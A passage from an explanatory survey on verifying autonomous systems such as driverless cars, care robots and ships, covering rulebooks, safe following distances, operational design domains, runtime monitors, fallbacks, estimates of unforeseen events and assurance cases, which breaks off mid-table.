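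In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, changing the order of priorities changed which vehicle the car hit. They fed the planner data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved the car into the opposite lane, where it had slightly more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault had priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

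The second rulebook thus favored the harder collision because the car would not be to blame for it. Some people will think this is right, since a car that swerves may hit someone who has done nothing wrong, while others will think that reducing harm matters more than avoiding blame. The rulebook makes this disagreement explicit but cannot settle it. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities after public debate.

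At the time, nuTonomy used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They also proved that ranking two rules that had no order, merging two of equal rank or adding a new rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses an existing preference. A regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Adding a rule higher up could reverse a preference, so designers should add a local rule about which side of the road to use before they add the rules about passenger comfort.

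### Proving that a system follows a ranking

Given a ranking, engineers can try to prove that a system follows it. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and two co-authors did this in a 2016 paper on the formal verification of ethical choices. They considered systems in which a separate agent makes the decisions, a design Fisher later recommended. The agent chooses between plans using an ethical policy that ranks principles by how serious it is to violate them. A model checker examines the agent's possible decisions.

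Suppose a drone is losing power and can land on a busy road, on a greenhouse or in a lake. Landing on the road endangers people, landing on the greenhouse damages someone's property, and landing in the lake destroys only the drone. If the policy ranks these harms in that order, from worst to least bad, the agent should choose the lake, or the greenhouse if the lake is out of reach. The model checker can check every combination of available landing sites.

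The 2016 paper proves that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan, given its beliefs. The proof takes the policy's ranking as given, so it would also succeed if the policy ranked greenhouses above people. Like other proofs about an agent's decisions, it also doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true. For example, the drone might mistake a crowded beach for empty sand. The method can therefore show that a system follows its policy, but someone else has to justify the policy.

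### A safe following distance

The duty of care in tort law requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a mathematical interpretation of it for driving. One part concerns the gap to the car in front. The gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, and the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time before it brakes. The smallest safe gap is

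d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, ρ is the reaction time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at B or less, with b smaller than B. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

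Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and a is 3 metres per second squared. On a dry road, with b at 4 and B at 8, the gap is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m

The table compares this with a wet road, using illustrative values.

| Situation | b (m/s²) | B (m/s²) | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 4 | 8 | 43 m |
| Wet road | 3 | 6 | 54 m |
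| Wet road, B known only to lie between 6 and 8 | 3 | 8 | 62 m |

The second row differs from the first because the context changes, and the third differs from the second because the rear car cannot determine how good the front car's brakes and tyres are. It therefore has to use the worst value in the range, as in an interval model. If it assumed the front car would brake at 6 m/s² and that car braked at 8 m/s², it could hit it at about 7 metres per second.

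Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define what the rear car must do when the gap becomes unsafe. During the reaction time it may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car stops. They prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states such guarantees as formal theorems, for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

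A formal rule can contain mistakes. An engineer at a car-parts company pointed out on LinkedIn a small error in the original derivation of the gap, and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected it.

A higher B makes the rule safer but traffic slower or sparser. If B had no limit, the car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap on the dry road would be 68 metres. At this speed, a lane of 5-metre cars would carry about 1,500 cars an hour with 43-metre gaps, but about 1,070 with 62-metre gaps. Defining "reasonable care" therefore means choosing how much risk to accept for how much traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make that choice, because it determines what each driver may assume about the others.

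### Can vague and disputed norms be formalised?

Many norms have no obvious translation into numbers. The British Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can, but not to cut in. People learn what this means from practice and from other drivers' reactions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "careful" depends on social norms, which change over time and become clearer through court cases.

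Engineers can reply that they do not need a general definition of "reasonable", because the following-distance rule only has to define it for one situation. If a court or regulator later disagrees, they can change B and recalculate the gap. This reply works well for distances and speeds, but it is less convincing for "highly distressed", which has no agreed unit. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) represents SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A user might then count as highly distressed to degree 0.7. This avoids a sudden jump between "calm" and "distressed", but someone still has to decide how the robot measures distress and what it should do at 0.7.

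Another objection is that stakeholders disagree about how to weigh values that may conflict, such as privacy and transparency, or safety and personal freedom. Calinescu and colleagues accept that a project may have to be cancelled if its stakeholders cannot agree, and they consider this a good outcome because it prevents the use of a system that violates people's norms. Rulebooks are a less drastic option because they can leave disputed priorities open. But a car in traffic has to do something, so in practice the manufacturer decides any priority left open. Calinescu and colleagues call for better ways to negotiate such questions and for criteria to decide when a discussion has gone far enough.

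Even an agreed rule fails if the system misjudges the context. If a car mistakes the wet road in the example for a dry one, it keeps a gap of 43 metres when it needs 54, and in the worst case it hits the car in front at about 8 metres per second. One remedy is to write the rule so that the system takes the safer action when it is unsure of the context. The car could use the wet-road values unless it has good evidence that the road is dry, and the care robot could call for help unless the user clearly refuses. The engineers then decide deliberately which mistake is worse, a choice they made by accident in the original fall rule.

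Some contexts have no safe default. Calling an ambulance against a patient's wishes and failing to call one that is needed can both do serious harm. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may last for days or weeks, whereas a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second, so its designers also have to decide how long an answer about consent remains valid.

The most serious objection is probably that a consistent set of rules can still be wrong. If a robot's only rule is never to call for help after a fall, its rule set has no conflicts or redundancies. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable situation. They see no clear way to tell when a rule set is sufficient.

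The check for gaps partly answers the objection, because it would reject the one-rule robot as soon as someone listed "a fallen user gets no help" as an undesired behaviour. Written rules are also easier to criticise than a principle or a trained network. Anyone who reads the original fall rule carefully can ask what happens if the user is unconscious. Engineers can then change the rule without retraining the whole system, if separate software enforces it while the robot runs. Formalising a norm therefore makes some mistakes much easier to find and correct, although the norm may still be wrong.

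### Rules drafted by language models

Writing and checking rules is slow (Feng and colleagues' nine case studies took about 140 hours), but language models might help. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* uses them to suggest common-sense relations between events, which the formal checks then use. Without these relations, a solver treats "call an ambulance" and "call emergency support" as unrelated, so it detects no conflict between a rule that requires the first and a rule that forbids the second. Calinescu and colleagues also mention a 2025 tool in which a language model helps people understand and repair faulty rules, but they give no error rate for it.

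Error rates matter because a rule set contains many rules. Suppose a model misstates the intended meaning of 2 per cent of the rules it drafts, and the errors are independent. The chance that a set of 39 rules contains at least one error is then

1 − 0.98³⁹ ≈ 0.55

To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the model could get only about one rule in 760 wrong.

The existing tools would catch some of these errors, such as a wrong deadline that creates a conflict. They could easily miss a fluent rule that is consistent with the others but doesn't mean what was intended. People wrote one such rule, "unless the person does not assent."

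Engineers could have two models draft each rule separately, then use a solver to check whether each draft implies the other. If not, the solver can produce a situation in which the drafts differ, such as a dressed but distressed user who asks for the curtains to be opened. A nurse can judge that case without reading any logic. The comparison would miss errors that both models make, which may be common if the models were trained on similar text.

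The same check could measure error rates. Engineers could give a model plain-English versions of the 233 rules and count each rule it drafts as correct only if it allows exactly the same behaviour as the experts' rule. Some differences might be the experts' mistakes, so people would have to review each one before counting it against the model.

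## What should a system do outside the conditions it was verified for?

The contracts for stopping at a pedestrian cover only daylight and dry roads. A car in service will eventually drive in rain at dusk, and it will have to act in a way that nobody has verified.

### Drawing the boundary

The operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry, is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. In the definition that Leahy and colleagues quote, an ODD can restrict the surroundings, area and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. An example would be "motorways by day, in dry weather, with no roadworks". The standard ISO 34503 gives manufacturers a common format for describing ODDs. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard exempts cars at Level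 5, the highest level of automation, because their domain is unlimited.

In an ordinary car, the driver notices snow and switches off the cruise control. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own operating limits. An operational design domain (ODD) that requires "good visibility" is therefore of little use unless the vehicle can measure visibility.

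Motorways are fairly easy to describe because engineers build them to a standard and the law keeps pedestrians off them. Homes are harder to describe because they aren't built to suit robots, and furniture, pets and visitors move about. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a home-robot study in which users can create new behaviours for the robot, so its tasks change too. The seabed has fewer people but is harder to observe. The same report describes an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes, without GPS, in currents that are only partly known. Its designers could specify a maximum current, but the vehicle might not be able to tell when the current exceeds it.

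*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adapts the idea to farm machinery. A version for ships, called an operational envelope, also includes the abilities of the human operators and the available fallbacks. That seems sensible, since a ship with an alert crew can safely enter waters that it could not safely enter alone.

### What a monitor can conclude

A runtime monitor checks a specification while the system is running. For the corridor robot, the specification was ¬B U T, which means that the robot must stay away from the foot of the stairs until it reaches the dock. A tool translates this formula into a small state machine that updates as events arrive. For each state, the tool computes whether future events could still satisfy the formula and whether they could still violate it.

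| The run so far | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The robot has docked without falling | True |
| The robot has fallen before docking | False |
| Neither has happened | Not yet known |

The first two verdicts are final. A robot stuck in the corridor for a year still gets "not yet known", because it could dock later.

Some specifications can get only one of the final verdicts, true or false, and some can get neither. "Never hit anyone" can become false, but it cannot become true while the robot is still moving. "Every request eventually gets an answer" can become neither, because a late answer may still come and so may another request. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable. If the home-care robot must call for help within 4 minutes, the monitor can report a violation as soon as 4 minutes pass without a call.

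*Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes monitors as almost a by-product of formal verification, because the engineers have already written down the properties and assumptions to watch.

Some warnings have to come before the system violates a requirement. Suppose a drone is 10 minutes from its base and uses 4 per cent of its battery per minute. It needs 40 per cent to get home, so a monitor that only reports when the battery is empty would warn too late. Fisher and colleagues suggest combining the monitor with a model that predicts battery use.

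### One alarm, three causes

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor detecting that a car's brakes no longer slow the car as quickly as required. The monitor cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

The right response depends partly on why the system is outside its verified conditions. Suppose the brakes in the pedestrian example slow the car at 3 metres per second squared instead of the guaranteed 4. At least three situations could produce that reading.

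| Cause | What has gone wrong | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rain has made the road wet | The car is outside its domain | Wait, or drive somewhere dry |
| There is sand on a dry road | The domain was described wrongly, since "dry" was meant to ensure good grip | Correct the description for every car |
| The brake pads are worn | The car itself has changed | Repair this car |

The sand example is realistic. Koopman mentions in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that sand or spilled oil can make even a dry road slippery. Leahy and colleagues call for methods to distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong. Sometimes more data is enough to tell which has happened. For example, if other cars brake normally on the same stretch of road, the fault is probably in the car.

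Meanwhile, the car has to keep people safe without knowing the cause. At 8 metres per second, it now needs 14.7 metres to stop instead of 12. To brake early enough, it would have to detect pedestrians at almost 19 metres, but its perception software is verified only to about 16. It could slow to 7.1 metres per second, at which it can again stop within 12 metres. That is enough if the cause is sand. But if the brakes are leaking, they may soon slow the car by only 2 metres per second squared, and it would then need 16 metres to stop even at the lower speed.

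### Changes that nobody listed

A car can use a rain sensor to detect rain, but nobody can fit a sensor for every condition that might matter. Often the problem is a combination of ordinary things. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if the person is a road worker holding the sign, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

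Out-of-distribution detectors look for any departure from the data used to build a system. They score how unusual each new observation is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing on the Moon. Part-way through each run, the benchmark introduced one of nine kinds of change. To compare false alarms, it set the threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of abnormal time steps and counted how many normal steps also triggered an alarm. The best detector had an average false-alarm rate of 37.8 per cent. The benchmark also measured how long each detector took to raise an alarm at its usual threshold, which was often much higher. The table gives both results for the detector that best separated normal from abnormal steps in each case.

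| Change | False alarms when catching 95% | Average delay at the usual threshold (maximum 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0% | 0.1 |
| An engine stuck in one setting | 50.9% | 45 |
| Slow drift in how the craft moves | 48.7% | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 84.6% | 323 |
| The main engine has a different effect | 87.6% | 334 |

The last row is the case most like the weakened brakes, and the detector raised no alarm in any of its 20 runs. Each reading may look normal when only the link between a command and its effect has changed.

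This demonstration used a single simulated craft, and the detectors learned from only 30 normal runs, so the numbers may not carry over to other systems. A detector for vehicle trajectories did better in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Its average delay was 8.2 steps when it had exact information about the coming change and 12.4 steps when it had none, and its false-alarm rate stayed stable.

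Published scores can also be misleading. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a 2026 ICLR paper, found that leading results often depended on two impractical aids: tuning the threshold on the test data and using the correct answers to turn misses into detections. Even untrained methods could match the leading detectors when given both aids. Without them, existing detectors did much worse on faults that change a system's dynamics but not the distribution of its data. The paper's own method, which checks whether a model of the dynamics still fits, beat the others on all eight new benchmarks. For the brakes, this would mean comparing the expected deceleration with the measured one.

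False alarms matter more when real problems are rare. If one time step in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 95 per cent of abnormal steps with a false-alarm rate of 37.8 per cent, only about one alarm in 400 is correct. A car could reasonably respond to such alarms by slowing down a little, but not by stopping on a motorway.

### Switching to a simpler controller

When an alarm is reliable enough to act on, the system can hand control to simpler software. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system, and a decision module can switch to a simple, verified backup. The advanced controller can be a neural network, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

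The argument depends on switching to the backup in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onward. The decision module may leave the advanced controller in control only if the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the advanced controller does before then.

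Suppose a car is x metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, and the backup controller brakes at b. The state is recoverable if v²/2b is at most x. If the module checks every Δ seconds and the advanced controller can accelerate at no more than a, it can stay in charge as long as

vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/2b ≤ x

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the third is the distance it would then need to stop. If v is 8 metres per second, a is 2 and b is 4 metres per second squared, and the checks are 0.1 seconds apart, the left side is 0.8 + 0.01 + 8.4, or about 9.2 metres. The backup has to take over if the wall is closer than that. At 7 metres it is too late to switch, because even under full braking the car would hit the wall at 2.8 metres per second.

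The backup is also verified only for certain conditions. If worn brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared and the calculation still uses 4, the module switches to the backup 9.2 metres from the wall and the car hits it at about 3 metres per second. Simplex protects against mistakes by the advanced controller, but not against a wrong assumption about the brakes or the road. It also does not help if both controllers rely on a camera that fails to detect the wall. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by applying the same idea to perception.

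For a real vehicle, the recoverable states are much harder to calculate than in this example. Engineers often use a cautious approximation, which can make the system switch when it doesn't need to. They can also do the calculation during the run. The design in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes everywhere the car could be in the next short period, does the same for other vehicles, and switches if the car's region overlaps another vehicle's or touches an obstacle.

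*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks commands while the system runs, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. Designs of this kind store a sequence of commands that has passed a safety check, replace it only when a new sequence passes, and carry it out if none passes in time. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks still need an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

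### Doing less

A degraded mode keeps the system working within tighter limits, as when the car slows to 7.1 metres per second. A company can also impose such limits on a whole fleet. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a taxi tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide, which left the fleet mainly on local roads. Waymo also recalled the software, partly because of how it handled closed freeway lanes. Narrowing the domain worked as a quick response because the fleet already had experience on local roads.

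A degraded mode needs its own verification, because it is often used when something has already failed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects underground mines and, if it loses its signal, retraces its path and lands. The team studied this fallback in a laboratory and in a simulated mine. The fallback needs a clear path and enough battery for the return, so, as in Simplex, the drone has to switch to it while it can still work.

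### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the most common fallback for ground vehicles, and for a robot in a warehouse it is usually safe. On a road, whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle stops. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of a malfunction. Nobody was hurt, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

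A stopped car can also endanger people outside it. Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns* describes how a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026 until police moved the taxi.

A stopped vehicle does not necessarily stay safe. On 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo taxis in San Francisco after a fireworks display. Some waited so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, and tow trucks had to remove several vehicles.

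"Come to a halt" is therefore too vague a specification. A better one would state where the car may stop, how long it may stay there and how it gets out of the way of an ambulance. On a motorway, the verified fallback might be to continue slowly to the next exit, which requires enough working sensors and steering to get there. If a car can't reach a safe stopping place from some stretch of road after a likely failure, that stretch should not be in its operational design domain (ODD).

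### Handing over to a person

Driverless taxi companies employ remote assistants to help cars in situations the software cannot resolve. Koopman argues that driverless taxis are not yet viable for general use without them, and that their safety depends on four things:

- The car has to ask for help when it needs it. This is difficult because learned software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
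- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the call.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
- Assistants must rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the car often cannot correct them. If an assistant says that a red light is green, the car may drive through it.

Koopman estimates that a remote assistant can take tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. In 20 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 600 metres. The car therefore still needs an emergency fallback to keep it safe until the assistant is ready.

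Assistants can also fall behind when many cars need help at once. If a power cut stopped 100 cars and five assistants spent 2 minutes on each case, the last cars would wait 38 minutes before getting any help. A real blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left hundreds of Waymo taxis standing at dark junctions. A test of one car with one attentive assistant would not reveal this problem.

### Recalculating the guarantee at sea

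The fallbacks described so far are fixed in advance. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a method called SAVE that changes the controller during operation and verifies the result.

SAVE first divides the ODD into situations. In an example with an autonomous ship, a situation consists of the numbers of nearby type A and type B vessels (each none, low or high) and whether the shortest time to a collision is short or long. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. Engineers use test data to estimate how often one situation leads to another or to a failure. A model checker then calculates the probability of failure from each situation. If that probability exceeds the permitted limit, the excess is the situation's criticality score.

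At sea, the ship updates the probabilities as it collects data. If its current situation no longer meets the requirements, SAVE finds the situation with the worst score and blocks it, meaning no run in the model continues beyond it. SAVE then recalculates the scores and repeats this until the requirements hold or it has blocked the maximum number of situations.

Vázquez and colleagues tested SAVE on a simplified ship model with 20 sets of random disturbances to the transition probabilities. A fixed controller violated the requirements in all 20 cases. SAVE removed the violations in 14 of these cases by blocking up to four situations.

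However, the requirements were extremely loose. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to avoid a collision only had to be below 0.99, and the probability of a near-catastrophic collision below 0.95. If the risk is the same in each situation, the second limit allows a near-catastrophic collision in almost 6 per cent of them. No operator would accept that, so the study shows that the calculation can work but not that the adapted ship is safe.

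A more basic problem is that, in the model, a run that enters a blocked situation stays there for ever without a failure. A real ship would make a crash stop, and if it is already close to another vessel, it may not be able to stop in time. The guarantee assumes that the stop succeeds, which the recoverability condition in Simplex requires engineers to prove. The team plans to add crash stops and a more complete simulation in later work.

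SAVE also handles only disturbances that change how often known situations follow one another. Its model cannot represent a drifting container, which is neither a type A nor a type B vessel.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers cannot list the events they have failed to foresee, but they can estimate how often such events will occur. Suppose a test fleet has driven for 10,000 hours and engineers have sorted every unusual event into kinds, such as "mattress on the road". If 25 kinds have occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hour brings a new kind is

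25 / 10,000 = 0.25%

The formula divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of observations. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains it by leaving out one observation at a time. If you remove one hour from the record, its event is new to the remaining hours only if none of them contains an event of that kind. That is true of 25 of the 10,000 hours, assuming no hour contains two of these one-time events.

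A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would cover another 10,000 hours on its first day. At a quarter of one per cent per hour, it could meet up to about 25 new kinds of event.

The estimate assumes that the hours are independent and come from the same conditions as the next one, so it fails if the fleet moves to a new city or winter arrives. It also assumes that someone notices and records every event. It counts a new kind of litter the same as a new way to hit a child, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be.

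The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If engineers record "mattress on the road" and "sofa on the road" separately, more kinds will have been seen only once and the estimate will rise. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. They estimate how much of a system's use falls into categories with too few examples, and this share rose as they split the same data into 14, 44 and then 78 categories. With still finer categories, about 95 per cent of use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They describe this as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated the results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to anything not yet seen.

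Software testers already use Good–Turing estimates. *STADS* (2018) treats bugs like undiscovered species and uses the estimate to put an upper bound on the remaining risk when a test campaign has found no errors. For driverless cars, *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends a simpler measure, the rate at which surprises arrive during testing. Engineers first have to separate real surprises, which reveal a gap in the requirements or the ODD, from ordinary bugs. They also have to investigate near misses, because a team that ignores surprises that caused no harm will record too low a rate.

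Reaching a low rate may require a lot of resources. Both rows in the table start from a 0.25 per cent chance per hour of a new kind of event.

| Unseen kinds | Rate of each | Chance of a new kind per hour after 10,000 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Once in 10,000 hours | 0.09% |
| 2,500 | Once in a million hours | 0.248% |

When the unknown hazards form a "heavy tail" of rare events, doubling the amount of testing achieves almost nothing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of these hazards before deployment may be economically infeasible. Reliable fallbacks then matter more than a longer list of known events.

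### When can testing stop?

Engineers who check the estimate every day and stop testing as soon as it is low enough are likely to stop on a day when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) provides an upper limit that remains valid however often people check it.

Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the developers want the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session to be below 10 per cent. An imaginary gambler multiplies their money by 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.1 after each session with one. If the true chance is r, the average multiplier is 1.1 − r. While r is 10 per cent or more, the gambler does not gain on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount is at most 5 per cent. Testing can stop when the gambler reaches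 that amount, which takes 32 sessions if no new kind of failure occurs. New kinds of failure are common early in testing, so the method combines many such series of bets with different stakes and starting times.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent. With an automated judge, only 896 sessions needed a fully reliable label, but the total rose to 8,943. A car would need a far lower limit than 10 per cent, and therefore far more testing.

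Like conformal prediction, the method can correct for a known difference between testing and use by reweighting the test results, but only if testing included every condition that will occur in use. If the test fleet has never driven in snow, reweighting cannot show how many new kinds of failure snow will cause.

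## How does the evidence become an argument for allowing use?

Before a robot goes into service, someone has to decide whether the proofs, simulations and trials justify allowing it. An assurance case sets out that justification in writing. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes it as a structured argument grounded on evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim concerns safety. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) gives a real example for a block of northern European airspace. Its main claim is that the block's operation is acceptably safe under international and European requirements.

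Leahy and colleagues contrast this with the older practice of showing that a system follows a general standard. A standard for lifts can list what usually goes wrong with lifts, but the developers of an autonomous robot have to base their argument on the particular robot and where it will operate.

### A small case for an inspection robot

Suppose a company wants its robot to patrol a radioactive waste store without supervision. The main claim, with invented figures, is that the robot will enter a forbidden zone on at most 1 per cent of patrols. The argument is that planned routes stay at least half a metre from every forbidden zone, and that the robot almost never strays that far from its route.

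| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned routes always keep half a metre from forbidden zones | A proof about the planner | Staff have moved some waste, and the planner's map is out of date |
| The robot strays half a metre from its route on at most 1 per cent of patrols | 1,000 simulated patrols without such an error | The simulated floor is dry, but the real one is sometimes wet |
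| The simulator is accurate enough for this store | 60 real patrols with position errors similar to the simulated ones | A technician cleared the aisles before each patrol |

The last column lists defeaters, the usual name for doubts that challenge a claim, its evidence or the argument from the evidence to the claim.

The 1,000 simulated patrols support an error rate below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only in the simulated store. The 60 real patrols alone would support only a rate below about 5 per cent. The case therefore relies on the simulation for the low error rate and on the trial to show that the simulation is realistic. The third row tests that realism by comparing the small position errors that occur on every patrol. Counting large errors would be a poor test, because if the real rate were 2 per cent, twice the limit, 60 patrols would still have about a 30 per cent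 chance of producing none.

A defeater can also invalidate the argument even when every row of the table is true. If a technician can steer the robot by remote control, it may enter a forbidden zone even though its planner and navigation work perfectly. The engineers could disable remote control inside the store, or add the assumption that nobody will use it there. When a part comes from a supplier, an assumption in the manufacturer's case can become a claim that the supplier's case has to support. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends building cases from modules in this way, much as contracts connect the parts of a system.

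Rushby requires the argument to be indefeasible, meaning roughly that no new information should overturn it. Nobody can be sure of that when the system's surroundings can't be fully described. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a more practical discipline, in which developers search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), record them and explain how they dealt with each one. Some doubts will remain, and someone must explicitly accept them before the case is complete.

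### Can confidence have a number?

The 1 per cent in the main claim about the robot is a failure rate, not a measure of how confident anyone should be in that claim. A reviewer might try to express that confidence as a separate probability.

Suppose the reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of four statements: the three rows of the table and the assumption about remote control. The main claim follows if all four are true. The chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5 = 20 per cent, so confidence in the main claim is at least 80 per cent. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four statements are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

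This method can penalise careful work. If the engineers split the same argument into 20 statements, and the reviewer is again 95 per cent confident in each, overall confidence falls to 36 per cent, assuming the statements are independent. Smaller statements should deserve more confidence than large ones, but no agreed rule sets how much more. A reviewer who compares only the overall figures might therefore prefer the vaguer case.

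Different kinds of evidence also often share assumptions. The simulation and the proof about the planner use the same floor plan. Suppose the reviewer has a 5 per cent doubt about each result, and 4 of those 5 percentage points concern the floor plan.

| Question | If the doubts were independent | With the shared floor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both results are right | 90% | 94% |
| Chance that both results are wrong | 0.25% | 4% |

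As with the parts of a car, ignoring the overlap makes little difference when an argument needs both results. When either result is enough by itself, as with a backup part or corroborating evidence, ignoring the overlap understates the risk sixteenfold.

Baconian approaches count the doubts, called defeaters, that engineers have resolved. If reviewers have listed eight defeaters and the engineers have resolved six, the result is written as 6|8, which is not a fraction and does not mean 75 per cent confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that confidence rises as engineers resolve defeaters, but that the method does not define by how much.

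A Baconian count usefully shows what is still open, but it counts a trivial doubt as much as a serious one. Engineers can therefore improve 6|8 to 26|28 by adding 20 easy doubts and answering them. A conscientious reviewer who finds 12 new problems turns 6|8 into 6|20, which looks worse although the robot has not changed and people now know more about it. Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence to reflect the severity of the defeaters as well as their number, which would help but requires someone to judge severity.

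The different kinds of evidence have no common scale. The 95 per cent confidence from 1,000 simulated patrols describes the long-run reliability of a statistical procedure, whereas a reviewer's 95 per cent confidence that the map is up to date is a personal judgement. A proof has no error rate of its own, and nobody has measured how often a model like the one it relies on leaves out something important. Multiplying these numbers gives a result that looks more precise than it is.

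Defenders of numbers can reply that the decision has to be yes or no, and that a reviewer who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. If one reviewer gives the map 99 per cent and another gives it 70, they know what to discuss. Even so, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby's framework also considers objections to a case and remaining doubts, rather than reducing confidence to a single measurement.

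*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the framework's probabilities mainly for comparisons, and leaves open whether producing them is worth the effort. It also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence. Such numbers seem best used for comparison, to show which step of a case is weakest or whether a new trial has strengthened it. A figure such as "81 per cent confident" is a poor threshold for deciding whether to allow a robot into a nuclear store.

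### Reactions, rules and principles

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) consider which evidence suits which kind of decision. They divide a system's behaviour into three layers and take their examples from flying.

| Layer | What it covers | Example | Suitable evidence |
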